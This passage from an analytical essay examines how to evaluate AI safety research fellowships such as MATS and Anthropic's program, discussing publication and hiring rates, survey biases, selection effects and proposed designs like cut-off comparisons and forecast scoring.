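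Turner's team kept revising its paper for much longer. The first version, in 2023, relied mainly on GPT-2-XL. For a version prepared for the 2025 ICLR conference, the team added Juan Vazquez as an author and moved most of the experiments to a Llama 3 model. This let them answer the objection that the method might work only on a small, outdated model.

The subliminal learning paper appeared in *Nature* almost nine months after the preprint, and the team added the Gemma replications in between. If Cloud and Le were in Anthropic's first cohort, their six-month fellowship ended about seven months before the *Nature* article came out.

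By then, Cloud had a job at Anthropic. More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined the company full-time. Hiring fellows may be a less visible way for a host to help their results spread, because fellows who stay keep a salary, computing resources and nearby colleagues while reviewers ask for more experiments. MATS fellows in the 2024 extension generally had to find independent funding to continue.

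## What can success stories teach about the design of fellowships?

These five projects have features in common, but forgotten projects may have had them just as often. Each of the five had a mentor with a strong record, most of the main experiments were cheap, and several produced a demonstration that people could describe in a sentence. A program that copied these features to get similar results would risk survivorship bias, the error of inferring the causes of success without looking at failures.

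To tell whether close mentoring is associated with success, we need to know how common it was among all projects, not just the famous ones. Suppose fellows complete 100 projects and five become famous, four of which had close mentoring. If 80 of the 100 projects had close mentoring, 5% became famous both with it (4 of 80) and without it (1 of 20). If only 50 had it, the rates are 8% with it (4 of 50) and 2% without it (1 of 50).

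Even that difference could easily be luck. If mentoring had no effect, the five famous projects would be a random draw from the 100. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the chance of drawing at least four from the closely mentored half is

[C(50, 4) × 50 + C(50, 5)] / C(100, 5) = 13,633,760 / 75,287,520 ≈ 18%

If all five had come from that half, the figure would be about 3%, which looks more convincing. But people looking for lessons seldom decide in advance to examine only mentoring. Someone who checks ten unrelated features, each present in half the projects, has about a 25% chance of finding at least one that all five successes share by luck.

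### How many fellows published, and how many were hired?

Anthropic's overall rates, over 65% published and over 35% hired, cover more than 200 fellows in several cohorts since early 2025. The first cohort's rates were higher, with over 80% producing papers and more than 40% joining the company, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's recruitment page. Anthropic does not explain on either page how it counted, or whether the 200 include people still in the program.

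The apparent decline may mean little, since recent fellows have had less time to publish. The first cohort was also small. Anthropic had planned for 10 to 15 people, and at that size one or two fellows could change the rate by ten percentage points.

Publishing a paper is much easier than producing an influential one. If 65% of 200 fellows have published, that is at least 130 people, and only four of them worked on the subliminal learning or persona vectors papers.

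MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 researchers since late 2021, more than 220 papers, over 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59. This h-index means that 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each, and the other 160 or so have at most 59.

These totals grow quickly whether or not the program improves. No more than about a year before that count, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* listed 446 fellows and 7,400 citations. The number of fellows has since risen by about 40%, while citations have more than doubled, partly because old papers keep collecting them. MATS takes the citation count from a Google Scholar profile, which is linked in one of its recruitment notices.

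The share of alumni who work in the field depends on which alumni MATS counts. MATS's notice for autumn 2026 gives 80%, but only for people who finished before 2025. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives about 80% for alumni in general, and the current website gives 75%.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* offers a more useful count. It uses MATS's tracker of alumni publications to count the people in each cohort who have at least one paper. Its table separates those who left after the main program from those who stayed for an extension, and lists anyone who attended more than once only under their latest cohort.

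| Cohort | Main program only | With extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Winter 2025–26 | 12 of 87 (14%) | not yet listed |

In the newest cohort, 14% of fellows had published, mainly because they had had so little time. In the four older cohorts, 69% had published, usually one or two papers. Fellows from winter 2023–24, the refusal project's cohort, averaged about 44 citations each, roughly a tenth of the refusal paper's own total.

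None of these figures shows what would have happened without the program. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked what 17 programs publish about their results. The list includes MATS, SPAR and Anthropic's program. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, although all of them have contact details for the many applicants they reject. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but never published its findings.

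### What do alumni credit?

MATS's 2024 survey of alumni from its first four rounds had a 46% response rate, and 49% of respondents had a job or internship in alignment. The share among all alumni of those rounds could be anywhere from 23%, if none of the non-respondents had such a position, to 77%, if all of them did. People with good news are probably more likely to answer, so the true share may well be below 49%, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

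A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS gives no response rate, but if the survey went to all of the roughly 446 fellows up to then, a little over a quarter replied. Respondents said the program had given them research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a reference from their mentor (21) and individual support from staff (13).

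MATS's summary of this survey says that connections and résumés dominate and that alumni named skills less often. That contradicts the count, in which alumni named skills most often. The summary makes more sense if MATS grouped résumés, connections and references, which together have 75 mentions. All three can help someone get hired without making them a better researcher.

The survey's publication figures, at least, can be checked against the tracker. Of the 53 respondents from the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts, 74% reported a publication, while the tracker lists one for 76% of everyone in those cohorts. This suggests that respondents were not much more successful than the rest. However, the tracker is more recent, so non-respondents had some extra months to catch up.

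There is no such check on what alumni believe the program caused. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS reported these two answers as one category, although, as Thomas-Walters notes, they mean very different things. In answers that could overlap with these, 10% said the program sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Alumni cannot observe the career they would have had without the program, so even honest answers are guesses.

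*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Chris Clay, uses more than 600 public profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, so its results don't depend on who answers a survey. About 80% of the alumni appeared to be still working in AI safety. Clay calls this figure preliminary and leaves open how many would have entered the field anyway. More than 10% had gone on to another fellowship, so several programs could claim credit for the same career.

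### Choosing able people or training them?

In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS and about 120 received offers. People who pass such a selection would probably do well without any training. The difference between fellows and rejected applicants therefore has two parts:

observed gap = effect of training + effect of selection

Suppose 60% of fellows publish, compared with 20% of rejected applicants. If 50% of the fellows would have published without the fellowship, training accounts for 10 points of the 40-point gap and selection for the other 30. Dividing the gap requires an estimate of how many fellows would have published anyway.

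One result from the 2024 survey suggests that selection matters a good deal. Thomas-Walters reports that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated would likely have found another way into the field. Kidd answers that MATS aims to speed up strong people's careers, even if some of them would have had those careers without the program. That is a reasonable goal, but it should be measured by how much sooner fellows enter the field, rather than how many do.

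Selection also distorts what a program learns about its own admissions tests. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a commercial coding test that three cohorts of applicants took. Applicants who met the admission bar outscored those who didn't in 70 to 78% of comparisons. Among fellows, though, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS considers this strong evidence against using the test.

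But these correlations cover only people who were admitted. Suppose the quality of someone's research is the sum of their coding skill and judgement, each scored out of 10, and a program admits anyone with a total of at least 10. Three fellows might score 9 and 1, 5 and 5, and 1 and 9 for coding and judgement. They do equally good research, so coding skill doesn't predict research quality among them, although a program that ignored it would admit worse researchers. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* acknowledges this problem for a different test and expects the correlation to be higher among all applicants. The coding test may still be useless, but finding out would require tracking the research of some people who failed it.

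Even a program that improves its fellows may not add researchers to the field. Thomas-Walters points out that if an equally good candidate would have taken the same job, the program has only changed who holds it. Anthropic's hiring rate is especially hard to interpret because the company chooses the fellows, watches them work for months and then decides how many to employ. The fellowship could be very good at identifying people to hire while teaching them very little.

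### Do the usual lessons hold up?

The most common advice is to find a strong mentor. Programs can't easily test this advice, because all their fellows have mentors and MATS chooses its mentors partly for their experience. In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni said mentorship provided a large part of the program's value, and 82% said the other fellows did. Less valuable mentors tended to have little time or little mentoring experience. This supports choosing a mentor who is available, but it doesn't show whether a famous mentor makes a famous result more likely.

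Advising fellows to aim for surprising demonstrations is riskier. Most attempts that failed went unpublished, so nobody knows how many there were. Surprise alone also isn't enough. One group of fellows found features for fictional villains, then learned that OpenAI had similar results. Searching for surprises also turns up flukes. Suppose fellows test 100 unlikely ideas, of which five are true. If their experiments detect 80% of true effects and give a false alarm 5% of the time, they will report four real discoveries and about five false ones. A program that encourages surprising claims should therefore set aside time and money to repeat the experiments.

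There is mild evidence against keeping projects short. In each of the four older MATS cohorts, people who stayed for an extension were more likely to have published (75% against 59% overall). More time probably helped, but these were also the people whose projects were going well. Comparing Anthropic's six-month fellows with its later four-month fellows can't settle the question, because the later fellows have also had less time since their fellowship ended.

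MATS has begun something close to an experiment with compute budgets. It gave summer 2026 fellows $12,000 for 12 weeks, or $1,000 a week. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offered $8,000 a month, nearly twice the weekly rate. The autumn cohort finished on 4 December 2026, so its publication record won't be informative for a year or more. The comparison will still be rough because the autumn program was two weeks shorter and added new subjects. The main experiments behind the five results would have fitted within the smaller budget, so they give little reason to expect a large effect.

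### Following everyone

A program could avoid much of this uncertainty by listing every project when it starts and reporting two years later what became of each one, including those that fellows abandoned. At present, abandoned projects become public only if someone chooses to post them. The program would also need to define success before the results come in. Otherwise it could pick whichever measure, such as papers published or jobs obtained, made its results look best.

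Conference proceedings and public career profiles already show who has published and who works in the field, so this wouldn't need another survey. Ideally, the person recording these outcomes wouldn't know who had been a fellow. Judging influence would take longer, and Kidd estimates that MATS's most important outcomes appear 6 to 18 months after the program.

Such a list would give proper success rates, but those rates would still reflect both whom a fellowship selects and how it trains them. To separate the two effects, Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who just got in with those who just missed.

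The two groups should have been almost equally promising when they applied, because ratings of junior researchers are so imprecise. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, collected by Lawrence Chan. The later ratings differed from the first ones by a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale, and the senior researcher had initially rated one of the two strongest performers "below average". In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Chan attributes such errors to short application forms, hurried reviewers and luck in interviews. Chan's examples of people who overcame rejection are less persuasive, because they include only researchers who later succeeded.

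### What happens just below the line?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) shows why it is worth comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. It studied young scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health. The researchers first checked that scores didn't bunch on one side of the funding cutoff, which would have suggested that someone was adjusting scores to help favoured applicants. They then repeated the analysis for applicants within 5, 10 and 25 points of the cutoff.

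The people who missed out received $0.29 million less from the agency on average over the next five years. Yet over ten years they published 3.6 more highly cited papers each than the narrow winners. The figures cover only those who stayed active in research, so part of the advantage could come from weaker applicants giving up, though the researchers argue that this doesn't fully explain it. Fellowships may work quite differently from grants, but a program that looked only at its winners would have concluded that the money made them more successful.

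Comparing applicants just above and below a cut-off doesn't suit every selection process. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, a study of postdoctoral fellowships, found that the method had "significant limitations" and advises researchers to test whether it is valid before using it. For example, in 2026 MATS sent roughly the top 600 applicants on a combined score to its mentors, but *MATS fellow selection* reports that mentors ranked almost none of the people just above the cut-off. Hardly anyone on either side of the cut-off became a fellow, so comparing the two groups would reveal nothing about the program.

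The better comparison is between the last people to receive offers and the first on the waiting list, which had about 63 names. With 63 people in each group, and about 60% of them ending up in the field, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 24 percentage points. Few programs are likely to have an effect that large. Pooling five such cohorts would lower the detectable difference to about 11 points.

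Rejected applicants also go on to get training. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of summer 2026 applicants said they had applied before. Others will have gone to SPAR or a similar program. The comparison would therefore measure the benefit of getting into MATS this time over whatever people do instead. That may be the more useful number for a funder choosing between programs.

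A more serious objection is that most of a program's impact may come from fellows well above the admission cut-off. In *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, an organiser found it plausible that the top one to five scholars produced most of the program's impact. A cut-off study could find no benefit for the 120th fellow and miss a large benefit for the best. Thomas-Walters replies that the best applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help. That is a good answer if the outcome is a job in the field, but a weaker one if it is a particular discovery. Without a fellowship, someone like Arditi might still have become a safety researcher but never worked on refusal.

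Choosing fellows by lottery from among the strongest applicants would address this objection. Kidd opposes it because mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with, and because a weaker cohort would waste time that the field may not have. A limited lottery would avoid most of these problems. When mentors can't decide between two applicants, they could toss a coin and record that they did.

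### Predictions made in advance

None of these comparisons would show whether mentors can recognise an important project before it succeeds. MATS already has reviewers grade each fellow's research plan during the program. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these grades barely predicted whether a fellow later published, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.08 in three cohorts. The grades might predict influence better, which MATS didn't test, but they give no reason to assume that experienced readers can recognise important projects early.

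Mentors could instead give a probability for a specific outcome, such as 100 citations within two years. The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose 3 of a mentor's 30 projects reach 100 citations in that time. A mentor who gave every project 10% would have the overall rate right but wouldn't have told the projects apart, and would score 0.09. A mentor who gave 60% to the three successes and 5% to the rest would score about 0.02.

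The same approach could test fellows' judgement, using MATS's test of research taste. In 2026, 393 applicants took the test, which asked them to assess an imaginary research project. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of those in the top category and 12% of those in the lowest, apart from applicants caught cheating. So far, this shows only that the test results partly match mentors' opinions. In a few years, MATS could check whether the results also predicted good research, as long as it follows all 393 applicants and not just those it admitted.
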